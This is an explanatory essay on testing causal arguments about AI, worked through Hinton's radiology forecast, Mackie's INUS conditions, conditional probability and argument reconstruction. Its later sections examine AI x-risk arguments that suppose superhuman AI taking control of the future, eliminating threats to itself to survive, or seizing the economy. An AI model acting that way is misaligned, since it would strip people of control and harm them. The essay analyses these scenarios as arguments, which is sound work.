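# How to Test a Causal Argument About What AI Will Do

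## What a causal argument claims, and why one true premise settles little

A causal argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from a fact or forecast about the technology and reasons through its effects to a conclusion about the world, such as that an occupation will vanish, that AI will advance faster than people can control it, or that very little will change. People act on such arguments when they choose careers or write laws. The starting point is often true, but whether the conclusion follows depends on the steps in between, and speakers tend to leave most of those out.

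One well-documented example comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, speaking at a 2016 conference in Toronto called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, according to the wording the podcast site Data Skeptic printed a year later. He said it was "just completely obvious" that in five years deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples, would do better than radiologists, though he added that "it might be ten years". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has already run off the cliff.

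A fuller version, which its poster marks as slightly paraphrased, appears in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* Its two reasons are that deep learning "can get a lot more experience" than a doctor and that "we got plenty of radiologists already". The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling at the time.

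### What came true and what did not

The longer of Hinton's two deadlines fell in late 2026, and his claim about reading images has held up fairly well. Deena Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists as early as 2017. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models. Most of them are designed to detect a single finding in a single type of image, which is far less than a radiologist does in a day.

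General-purpose models took longer. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested doctors and five leading AI models on 50 difficult cases. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within a year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came close to human experts on raw accuracy on a newer set of 200 cases, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on the main measure, which penalises confident wrong answers. Specialised models do better still on some tests. Harrison.ai, an imaging company, reports in *Domain beats generalist where it counts* that its own model scored 86.5 on mock cases from the British radiology fellowship exam, where the pass mark is 73.2. So the five-year date was wrong for anything beyond narrow tasks, and the ten-year date was roughly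 right.

Radiologists, meanwhile, became more numerous and better paid. Researchers at Yale counted 34,328 practising in the United States in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022 (*Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie). Training also expanded, with residency positions rising from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. Average pay in 2025 was $571,000 in one survey, up 9% in a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026), and $609,684 in another (AuntMinnie, *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*). In May 2026 American employers had 7,469 open radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

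Britain looks similar. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortage of consultants at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts. This figure needs some care because the College represents the profession and measures the shortage against the staffing it thinks safe care requires, which is more than hospitals have money to hire. During 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, but the consultant workforce still grew 4.3%.

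In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

### The links between the premise and the advice

A *premise* is a statement that an argument starts from. Hinton's main premise was that deep learning would soon read images better than radiologists do, and he concluded that people should stop training radiologists. According to Gans, Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but his advice depended on many matters outside that expertise.

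A *link* is one step of an argument, from a premise or an earlier step to the next claim, and a *chain* is a series of links in which each step depends on the ones before it. Hinton's advice follows from his premise only if software that does well on tests also does well in hospitals. Hospitals must be allowed, and willing, to let it read scans without a doctor. Reading scans must make up so much of the job that little remains once software does it, and no large amount of new work can appear to fill the gap. Hinton stated none of this on stage. The one supporting premise he did offer, that there were already plenty of radiologists, seems weak given the shortages that followed.

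Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true. Hinton's argument as he stated it is not valid, because software could read images better than doctors while hospitals still needed more doctors. Adding the missing links as premises makes the argument valid, but it is still unsound because several of those premises were false. Identifying the false premises is more useful than calling the original argument invalid, because critics then know which claims to examine.

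There was reason from the start to doubt that models that did well in tests would do as well in hospitals. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model meets images from a hospital it was not trained on. An early kind of computer-aided diagnosis for mammograms had also done better in trials than in clinics. The FDA approved it in 1998, after trials in which doctors with the software outperformed doctors without it, and by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

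Researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that they spent 36% of their time reading scans. The Royal College's 2025 figure for British consultants is 48%, which includes sessions with a trainee alongside. The rest of the job includes advising other doctors, meeting about individual patients, and teaching. A reader commenting on Mousa's article objects that many American radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, and for them the share must be much higher. Still, for the average hospital radiologist, even software that read scans perfectly would take over about half the work at most.

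Growth in scanning can cancel a saving of that size. The number of complex scans that British radiologists must report rose by an average of 5.9% a year from 2020 to 2025, a pace that would increase the total by 77% in ten years. Suppose software did all the reading, and the rest of the work grew in step with the scans. A department that spent 48% of its time on reading would need 0.52 × 1.77, or about 92%, of its original hours after ten years. If reading took 36% of its time, it would need 113%. This arithmetic is crude, but it shows that the workforce could stay about the same size even if its central task were fully automated.

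Mousa adds an economic reason to expect such growth: doctors order more scans when scans become faster or cheaper. After hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General got through 98% more CT work within a year, and none lost their jobs. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. In Britain's present boom, however, the demand link failed mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Three-quarters of departments use AI, but only one in five say it has reduced their workload, so it can hardly have made reading scans cheap enough to cause a surge in orders. The College points to an ageing population, new clinical guidelines and heavier use of scans in emergency departments as causes of the growth.

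The remaining links are legal and financial. In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. The FDA sets a much higher bar for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Malpractice insurers object that one faulty program can harm many patients at once, and some contracts now exclude any diagnosis that software makes alone. Newer products are designed to fit these limits. First Read, a tool that drafts reports on chest X-rays, received a special FDA designation in 2026, and AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* describes a design that leaves final approval with the radiologist.

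People who know the field disagree about which of these links mattered most. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that they "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes this claim and argues against it. If Katz is right, the rules are the main thing protecting radiologists' jobs, and changing them could hurt radiologists quickly. The figures on working time and demand suggest that the harm would be partial even then. Nobody can settle this from the record so far, because the rules have kept unsupervised reading too rare to show what hospitals would do without them.

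A more modest forecast than Hinton's was possible without hindsight. Gans and his co-authors discussed his remark soon afterwards in their book *Prediction Machines*. They looked at what radiologists actually do and listed five roles that would remain for people in the short and medium term, including choosing the image, interpreting the machine's output and overriding it. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles. The information behind their forecast was available to anyone who asked what the job consisted of.

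Replacement is also only one way for AI to affect the profession. A *pathway* is a route by which a cause can raise or lower the chance or size of an outcome, and one cause may have several pathways with opposite effects. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, propose a less obvious one, in which AI may absorb the routine work on which beginners used to learn and so block entry to an occupation that still needs people. Their figures concern radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners and are not doctors. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than a labour market of its size would normally have. That shortage is consistent with their proposal, but an ageing workforce could explain it just as well.

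### Causes as parts of a sufficient set

Much of the trouble with such arguments comes from the word "cause". A *necessary* condition is one the result can't happen without, and a *sufficient* condition is one that guarantees the result. A physician's final read is necessary for Medicare to pay for a scan, but it is not sufficient, because the claim can fail for other reasons. Someone who hears that AI "will cause" the end of radiology may think that good enough software guarantees that end, but causes in ordinary life rarely guarantee their results.

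The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the standard analysis in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). Suppose experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They mean that the short-circuit, the flammable material nearby and the lack of a working sprinkler were together enough to cause the fire, and that the other two conditions would not have been enough without the short-circuit. The short-circuit was not sufficient by itself, because there would have been no fire without the flammable material, or with a working sprinkler in the right place. It was also not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have set the house alight instead.

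Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In his notation, A is the short-circuit, X is the rest of its set, and Y stands for all the other sets that could have started a fire. A is an INUS condition of the fire if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for it, while neither A nor X alone is sufficient.

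"Necessary" is a little strong here, as Mackie observed, because something else might have taken A's place in the set. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007) states the later version of the theory with "non-redundant" instead. The difference matters for forecasts. In the radiology case, A is software that reads scans as well as a doctor, but cheap human readers abroad could take much the same place in the set.

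On this analysis, saying that A caused a result usually means claiming that A is a condition of this kind, that A was present, that the rest of its set was present, and that no rival set was. Fire investigators can check each claim by tracing the course of the fire. A forecaster works before the event, and the software's arrival confirms only that A is present. It doesn't show whether X is also present, which would take permissive rules, willing insurers, a job that consists mostly of reading, and flat demand. It also doesn't rule out Y, since a long enough hiring freeze could shrink the profession without AI.

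Mackie also pointed out that a causal question is incomplete until we specify the range of cases it covers, which he called the causal field. The answer to "What causes influenza?" is different for human beings in general than for people already exposed to the virus, only some of whom fall ill. Part of the dispute over Katz's remark depends on the choice of field. Among American hospitals under present payment rules, better software makes little difference to how many radiologists are needed, because every scan needs a doctor's signature. Without the signature rule, the same improvement might make a large difference. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the software and still give opposite answers if only one of them holds the rules fixed.

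### What one confirmed premise is worth

Mackie's conditions are either present or absent. A forecaster has to deal in degrees, and probability supplies them. A *conditional probability*, written P(C|A), is the probability of C on the assumption that A is true. Let A be the premise and C the conclusion. Then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A)

The first product covers cases where the premise holds, and the second covers cases where it fails but the conclusion comes about some other way. Mackie's two gaps correspond to the two conditional probabilities. P(C|A) is below 1 because the rest of A's set may be missing, and P(C|not A) is above 0 because other sets can produce C.

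Take A to be "by 2026 software reads scans as well as radiologists" and C to be "by 2026 the country needs far fewer radiologists". The numbers are for illustration. Someone in 2016 is 80% sure of the premise, so P(A) = 0.8. Aware of the other links, this person sets P(C|A) at only 0.3, a figure that already rolls together every remaining step of the chain. P(C|not A) is 0.05. Then

P(C) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25

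Once the premise comes true, the probability of the conclusion becomes P(C|A), which is 0.30. A decade of progress in image reading has confirmed one of the more striking technical forecasts of its time, but has changed the probability of the conclusion by only five percentage points.

A little algebra shows why. The rise on learning A is P(C|A) − P(C), and substituting the formula for P(C) gives

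rise = P(not A) × [P(C|A) − P(C|not A)]

Here that is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The first factor is how much doubt there was about the premise. The second is how much difference the premise makes to the conclusion. If either is small, the news is worth little, however impressive it may be in itself. With P(C|not A) kept at 0.05, the results are these:

| P(A) beforehand | P(C given A) | P(C) beforehand | P(C) once A is known | Rise |
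|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Confirming a premise should change a forecast a lot when the premise was in real doubt and the remaining links are strong, as in the bottom row. But when P(C|not A) is also high, meaning the conclusion was likely even if the premise was false, confirming the premise should change the forecast little.

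When most people already expect a premise to hold, learning that it failed changes the forecast more than learning that it held. If the premise in the first example had turned out false, the forecast would have dropped from 0.25 to 0.05, four times as far as it rose when the premise was confirmed.

Two things complicate the use of the formula. First, "the premise" may be several claims of different strength. CheXNet confirmed in 2017 that software could match radiologists on one disease in one kind of image. Near-human accuracy on a wide range of hard cases is a much stronger claim that was still in serious doubt in September 2025, so it deserved a larger response when it was confirmed. Second, the formula gives the effect of learning only A, but real news usually contains more information. A report that software had read scans accurately for a year across forty hospitals would confirm the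 premise and also strengthen the step from test to hospital, so P(C|A) would need to go up too.

Some people now use the radiologists' good decade to argue the other way. Gans compares the profession to a canary in a coal mine, reasoning that because a job at clear risk has survived, people should be more confident that AI will not displace human workers. The premise is true, but it applies to another occupation only to the extent that the occupation shares what protected radiologists. A commenter on Mousa's article doubts that software developers have that protection, since no regulator or insurer requires a human to sign off on their work. Mousa has a similar reservation about content moderation, where machines already make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

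## Writing the argument out as numbered steps

Hinton argued that good software would lead to fewer radiologists, and Gans argues that jobs elsewhere are safer because radiologists are thriving. Both conclusions depend on unstated steps. Writing out the whole argument as a numbered list, including the unstated claims, makes those steps much easier to find. Philosophers call this reconstructing an argument. It takes practice, and even philosophers can find it surprisingly difficult with a short text, according to van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*.

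### From a remark to a list

The conclusion comes first, and it should be specific, because it is hard to tell which premises a vague conclusion needs. A forecast should have a date and a threshold. For example, "AI will replace radiologists" might become "by the end of 2026, the United States will have fewer than half as many practising radiologists as in 2016". Advice should specify who ought to do what, how much, and by when.

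The premises that the speaker gave come next, with one claim on each line. You can find missing premises by trying to describe a case in which every listed premise is true and the conclusion is false. If you can do this without contradicting yourself, the argument isn't valid, and the case you described usually shows what is missing. Medicare's rule on final reads provides such a case for Hinton's argument, so the argument needed a premise about payment.

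Often several different premises would close the gap, and the fairest choice is one the speaker would accept. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a Princeton seminar in which students diagrammed arguments and put a dashed border around "charitable assumptions required by the argument". The border shows which premises the analyst added, which is useful if the speaker later objects to one of those.

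A premise added to close the gap is useful only if it makes a claim that someone could check. Adding "if all these premises are true, so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid, but we learn nothing about the argument from it.

The next step is to cross out the premises one at a time and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, it depends on the premise you removed. If it does, the premise either adds detail or belongs to a separate reason for the same conclusion. The Princeton diagrams show this with brackets. Claims share a bracket when each must be plausible for any of them to support the conclusion, and independent reasons get their own brackets. Refuting one claim therefore removes the support of every claim in its bracket but doesn't affect the other brackets.

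The last task is to label each premise by kind. The scheme below comes from *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), which uses it to sort what podcast guests said about AI. The examples are from radiology.

| Kind | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | X is or was the case | Radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time reading scans |
| Causal claim | X brings about, changes or prevents Y | Cheaper scans lead doctors to order more of them |
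| Forecast | X will happen | Software will outperform radiologists within five years |
| Value | X is good or bad | It is bad to train people for jobs that will vanish |
| Definition | X counts as Y | A radiologist who only signs reports still counts as employed |

The analyst can use the label to decide how to check a premise. Records can settle many facts, and experiments or comparisons can test causal claims, but data cannot settle a value. In this scheme a forecast is a prediction with no cause attached, so the analyst can also ask why the predicted event would happen. The answer is normally a causal claim, which gets its own line.

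### A sceptical argument: human frailty

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed three arguments that critics make in the media against worrying that AI could cause human extinction. One of them, the Argument from Human Frailty, starts from the observation that AI does serious harm only in combination with human failings, such as poor foresight, carelessness or malice in the people who design, use and regulate it. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

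1. AI can pose an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties. (From 1 and 2)
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway, apart from existential risk.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
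6. So there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios. (From 3, 4 and 5)

The argument is valid, and the conclusion depends on every premise. Premises 1 and 2 are causal claims, premise 4 is mainly a value judgement, and premise 5 combines a causal claim with a judgement about spending.

Swoboda and colleagues call premise 5 "open to debate". A reason to work on human failings doesn't obviously justify neglecting everything else. They add that preventing the relevant failings may require research on takeover scenarios, because otherwise nobody would know which failings matter most. A defender of the premise could answer that there isn't enough money for both, but would have to show that this is true.

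Premise 5 is close to the too-easy line described above, since it is mostly a claim that the earlier steps are enough. Two more specific premises could replace it. One is that work on human frailty would remove so much of the risk that research on takeover would add little. The other is that whatever this research did add would be worth less than other uses of the money. Both can be investigated, and neither seems obviously true.

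Premise 1 is also open to question, because researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. A defender can reply that combining results carelessly is a human frailty. But if every possible counterexample counts as frailty, premise 1 is trivially true of any technology, and the advice to reduce frailty is too vague to follow. Once the defender lists specific measures, research on takeover scenarios may be among them. An ambiguous term such as "frailty" can make a step in an argument fail in this way.

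Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough to manage the risk. This is a problem for premise 2, because knowing that the risk depends on those failings is little help if people can't overcome them.

A spending threshold would also make the dispute clearer, because "significant resources" could mean almost any amount. If the conclusion were "until 2030, governments should spend nothing on takeover scenarios", premise 5 would have to rule out funding even one small research team. If the conclusion were only that work on these scenarios should get less than half of all spending on AI safety, many people who worry about takeover could accept it.

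### An argument for worry

The philosopher Richard Chappell published a deliberately minimal argument on the other side in January 2026. Chappell (2026), in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, asks anyone who disagrees with the conclusion to say which premise they reject. In shortened form:

1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and there is at least a 1% chance that it does so within five years.
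2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive this.
3. Even if progress is slower, it is highly credible that humanity could gradually lose power.
4. Credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment warrant urgent further investigation and precautions. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is such a risk.
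5. So AI risk warrants urgent further investigation and precautions.

Crossing out premises shows which parts the argument doesn't need. The words "sooner or later" can go, because premise 4 requires only a 1% chance within ten years, so proving that superintelligence is not inevitable would not refute the argument. Premise 3 can also go, since it belongs to a separate reason. That reason has a gap as written, because premise 4 covers only near-term risks and premise 3 gives no date.

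The first commenter on the post rejects premise 1 because they think any given decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, and that current language models are not a step towards it. Chappell replies that we should assign a higher probability to a decade of surprising progress, in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than to a decade picked at random.

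The commenter's other objection is more useful for learning to reconstruct an argument, because it concerns things the argument leaves out. The commenter says that AI risk is not neglected, because companies, universities and governments already work on it, and that it is not tractable, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet.

The argument is valid without any claim about neglect or tractability, because premise 4 applies to every credible near-term risk. The objection shows that premise 4 is too broad. A risk might be credible and still not warrant *further* work, if present efforts were enough or more would achieve nothing. Chappell could repair the premise by restricting it to risks that present efforts do not adequately cover and that more work could reduce. The argument would then need two new premises, stating that AI risk meets each condition. Chappell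 answered the objection about timing but did not comment on this one, citing too little knowledge of safety research.

The last commenter puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. Written-out premises make it possible to see what that figure commits someone to. If there is a 1% chance of superintelligence within the decade, the chance that it also causes extinction within the decade can be at most

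10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000. Anyone who finds that too low must either raise the estimate of extinction or reject Chappell's 1%. But the two people are also using different periods. Premise 2 is about whether humanity would *long* survive, and a catastrophe could come well after the ten years are up. The commenter agrees that there should be some investigation and disputes only the word "urgent", which has no threshold either.

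### Why causal claims come first

Both examples took some effort to reconstruct, so readers may want to know where missing premises usually are. Truong and colleagues have the largest relevant dataset, drawn from transcripts of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose interviews often run for two or three hours and have included many prominent AI researchers and executives. The first version of their study, from December 2025, used 463 transcripts.

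Language models extracted the arguments from the transcripts. In the first version, one model split each transcript into passages on a single topic. Two models then separately summarised the passages and extracted a conclusion, its premises and the relations between them, and a third model compared the results and made the final decision. The models labelled each premise by kind and recorded whether the speaker had stated it. They inferred unstated premises by assuming that the speaker was trying to be coherent and working out what else had to be true for the conclusion to follow, which is the same test as imagining true premises with a false conclusion.

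Human coders then checked samples of the chains. They faulted 11 of 109 in an early round. After the researchers revised the procedure, the coders accepted 196 of 200. One coder had noticed that the early output altered some premises, but this problem seemed largely solved in the later round. That coder compared the chains with summaries of the interviews, so they could have missed mistakes in the summaries.

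The current version, from September 2026, covers 2,597 chains, most of them with four to seven premises. Causal claims make up 28.4% of all premises. Speakers left 32.3% of these causal claims unstated, but they stated 90.9% of their factual premises. Unstated causal claims therefore make up about 9.2% of all premises. A listener who checks only what a speaker says will spend much of the time on facts and miss about a third of the causal claims.

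Speakers omit values and definitions more often than causal claims, leaving 42.5% of values and 39.7% of definitions unstated. But many unstated values are uncontroversial. The first version lists "Humanity being destroyed is bad" as an unstated premise of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence. His opponents would hardly dispute that premise.

A better reason to start with causal claims is that disagreements between optimists and pessimists often begin there. Truong and colleagues paired chains with opposite attitudes on the same topic and looked for root disagreements, which are those that don't result from an earlier disagreement in the chains. On existential risk, 40.1% of root disagreements were about causal claims, compared with the 28.6% expected if disagreements had simply followed how common each kind of premise was.

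For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy disagrees, arguing that an existential disaster allows no second chance. Neither thinks extinction would be acceptable, so debating values wouldn't settle their disagreement. They would do better to ask whether the defending systems could act before the damage became permanent.

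The exact figures depend heavily on how the models do the extraction. In the first version of the study, about half of the causal claims and more than 90% of the values were unstated. In both versions, speakers state nearly all their facts, fewer of their causal claims and the smallest share of their values. Truong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models were too ready to attribute conflicts to causal differences, and the same bias could have inflated the 40.1% figure. Some of the labels are also debatable. The first version classed as a fact LeCun's claim that design can control how AI behaves, although it is plainly a causal claim.

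The pairings also support the advice to state the conclusion precisely before anything else. The models counted two conclusions as incompatible only if one speaker could not hold both. On existential risk, 7,526 of 9,182 pairs were incompatible. On employment, only 869 of 2,358 were (37%), so in most pairs about jobs the optimist and the pessimist did not contradict each other.

### Does a longer argument have more to go wrong?

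Writing an argument out as numbered steps nearly always makes it longer, and some people consider length a fault in itself. In the LessWrong post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner says that a strong argument fits into a sentence or two. "The longer your argument, the more details that have to be true," Zoellner writes, and the more likely it is to contain a mistake. Zoellner therefore ignores long lists of reasons to expect catastrophe.

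One reply calls this "obviously wrong". How long an argument has to be depends partly on what the listener already accepts, since a newcomer needs explanations that a specialist can skip. Many details also only clarify which argument the speaker has in mind, so the conclusion can still be true if one of them is false.

Another commenter accepts both points but defends part of Zoellner's claim, arguing that leaving a premise unstated does not make the argument more likely to be right. The argument's strength depends on how many premises it needs, stated or not, and how likely each one is.

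This seems the right way to settle the dispute, and probability theory supports it. If a conclusion needs both A and B, then P(A and B) can't be higher than P(A), so each further condition lowers the probability that all of them hold or leaves it unchanged. If A and B are separate reasons, each sufficient by itself, then what matters is P(A or B), which can't be lower than P(A). An added line can therefore weaken or strengthen an argument, depending on whether it is a further condition or a separate reason. Zoellner's worry properly applies to arguments in which every step is a condition, such as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's chain of premises about power-seeking AI.

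Some premises matter more to a conclusion than others. In the first version of their study, Truong and colleagues list 31 premises for Yampolskiy's conclusion that superintelligent AI poses catastrophic risks which nobody can adequately control. One premise compares publishing advanced AI openly to distributing nuclear weapons. Dropping it would weaken the argument little, because the conclusion concerns all superintelligent AI, published or not. But the conclusion is hard to support without the premise that control is impossible, or something close to it, so a critic would learn more from examining that premise than from counting all 31.

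Hinton's argument about radiologists, however, would easily pass Zoellner's test because it fits into two sentences, but its trouble came from unstated premises. A rule against long arguments would also affect the two sides of the AI debate unequally, since Truong and colleagues find that pessimistic conclusions rest on more premises than optimistic ones on the same topic.

### Whether practice improves reasoning

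Researchers have tested reconstruction mainly as a way of teaching. In argument mapping, students draw claims as boxes and join them with lines that show which claims support which. The researchers report effect sizes, meaning the gain divided by the spread in test scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Van Gelder, who helped develop the method and its software, pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses and found an average gain of about 0.7, rising to 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. Most students improve by about 0.11 during a semester anyway, so the courses account for roughly 0.6. Clearinghouse Unterricht (2023), an education research service at the Technical University of Munich, cites an average effect of 0.30 for teaching critical thinking by any method. But many of the 26 studies were unpublished, and all of them compared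 students' scores before and after a course. At the time, nobody had run a large randomised trial.

Cullen and colleagues added a comparison group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students took their 12-week seminar. The comparison group was 56 students who did not take it, many of whom had wanted a place. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission exam, the seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by about 0.5, an effect size of 0.71. A grader who did not know who wrote each essay also gave higher scores to essays by 15 seminar students than to essays by 44 students from a lecture course, an effect size of 0.87.

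However, the researchers could not assign students at random, and the seminar involved more than diagrams. Students spent five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received detailed individual feedback. Van Gelder's average may be too high, because many earlier studies used a critical thinking test on which, according to Cullen and colleagues, mapping has shown effects three times as large as on the law school questions.

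A smaller trial tested whether drawing an argument as a diagram helps more than writing it as an outline. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011) describes 81 psychology students who spent eight weeks learning to map arguments, learning to write them as indented outlines, or doing neither. Both trained groups beat the untrained group on inductive reasoning. The mappers also beat it on evaluation, and the outliners on analysis. The two trained groups did not differ significantly from each other. With only about 27 students in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no reason to think that someone who prefers a numbered list needs to learn mapping software. None of these studies tested whether the training improves forecasts.

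## Finding the weak link

Once an argument is in numbered steps, you can test each link separately. Most links in a serious argument will hold, so it helps to know where arguments about AI tend to fail. The five faults below come from well-known arguments or forecasts, and each has a fairly quick test.

### A word that changes meaning

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts set out the usual case for expecting a catastrophe from AI, and then looked for holes in it. As Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, presents it, the case has three steps, slightly shortened here:

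1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes that goal-directed superhuman systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it.

You can test for a shift in meaning by replacing the key word with the same definition at every step. One strict definition of "goal-directed" is utility maximisation. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and a maximiser always does whatever it expects to score highest. Step 2 is plausible on this definition, because nearly any resource could help raise the score. Grace imagines one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. They could settle for red cubes, but if energy is scarce, each has a reason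 to take it from the other.

The main economic reason for step 1 supports a much weaker claim. Companies want systems they can give an objective to without a person planning every move. A system can meet that need if it tends to bring about the objective in ordinary conditions. Grace describes a spectrum with a thermostat at one end and, at the other, a system that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. A robot running on a huge list of if-then rules could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to make it tidier.

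With the strict definition, step 2 looks reasonable but step 1 lacks support. If maximisers are as hard to use safely as step 2 implies, buyers even have a reason to avoid them. The loose definition makes step 1 look reasonable but leaves step 2 without support.

Defenders of step 1 can add that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, which would push it towards the strict end. Grace doubts that this push always works. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

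The case for worry could still be right, because a definition between the loose and strict ones might make both steps true. Grace grants that humans, though poor maximisers, are already enough like them to be alarming. The dispute is therefore about how much goal-directedness would be enough for a disaster and how much training and the market will produce. Companies have since built agents that work through long programming jobs, which makes step 1 much better supported on the loose definition. Treating those agents as proof of step 1 on the strict definition would be switching definitions again.

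### Throwing away specific evidence

The following argument reaches an absurd conclusion. The number of children a stranger has is a whole number that a computer could store in 32 bits. More than 99.9% of the whole numbers that fit in 32 bits are above a million, so the stranger probably has more than a million children.

The example and the name for this mistake come from the forum post *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution*. X is the specific evidence (this is a count of someone's children), Y is a vaguer description that X implies (this is a 32-bit number), and A is the conclusion. The reasoner needed P(A|X) but used P(A|Y) instead. Since X implies Y, P(A|X and Y) equals P(A|X), so replacing X with Y can only lose information.

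Discarding a detail between steps is sometimes harmless. If Bob is a practising doctor, he can prescribe medicines, so he can probably prescribe the diabetes drug Ozempic. If Bob is a vet, he can also prescribe medicines, but the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. The test is to put the discarded detail back and ask whether the conclusion still looks likely.

The post applies this test to "The Problem", an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. The post illustrates the essay's argument with an AI that builds football stadiums by itself, though its author admits this is a caricature. In this version, the AI will show many goal-directed behaviours. Systems that pursue goals often try to eliminate agents that threaten them, because survival helps with almost any goal, so the stadium builder will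 probably try to eliminate threats. But building a stadium involves dealing with unreliable suppliers, negotiating over planning and deciding where to spend money, and none of these tasks obviously requires eliminating anyone.

One reader of the post defended MIRI by objecting that people already know how to build stadiums and can check the work, which wouldn't be true of a task like ending all disease. Another pointed out that the summary skips MIRI's section on how badly developers control which goals an AI acquires. That reader also thought a stadium too modest an example, since an AI told to maximise a stadium's income for ever would have much more to gain from taking over the economy. The author answered that the argument assumes only that the AI builds stadiums, not that it has a safe goal. Readers who start by asking what the AI has an incentive to do have already assumed the disputed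 step.

One commenter offered a useful piece of mathematics. When X implies Y,

P(X|Y) ≤ P(not A|Y) ÷ P(not A|X)

Suppose 99% of goal-pursuing systems would try to eliminate threats, but only half of stadium builders would. Then stadium builders can make up at most 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 2%, of goal-pursuing systems. Dilution can mislead this badly only when the specific case is rare within the general class, just as plausible family sizes are rare among 32-bit numbers. The commenter thinks AIs that carry out long projects are typical goal-pursuers, and that the detail MIRI drops therefore can't matter much.

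The author's best reply is that nobody has a real distribution over "goal-pursuing systems". The class comes from a thought experiment, and under most ways of counting its members, the systems that do any particular job would be a tiny share. So no data supports either the 99% figure or the claim that project-running AIs are typical.

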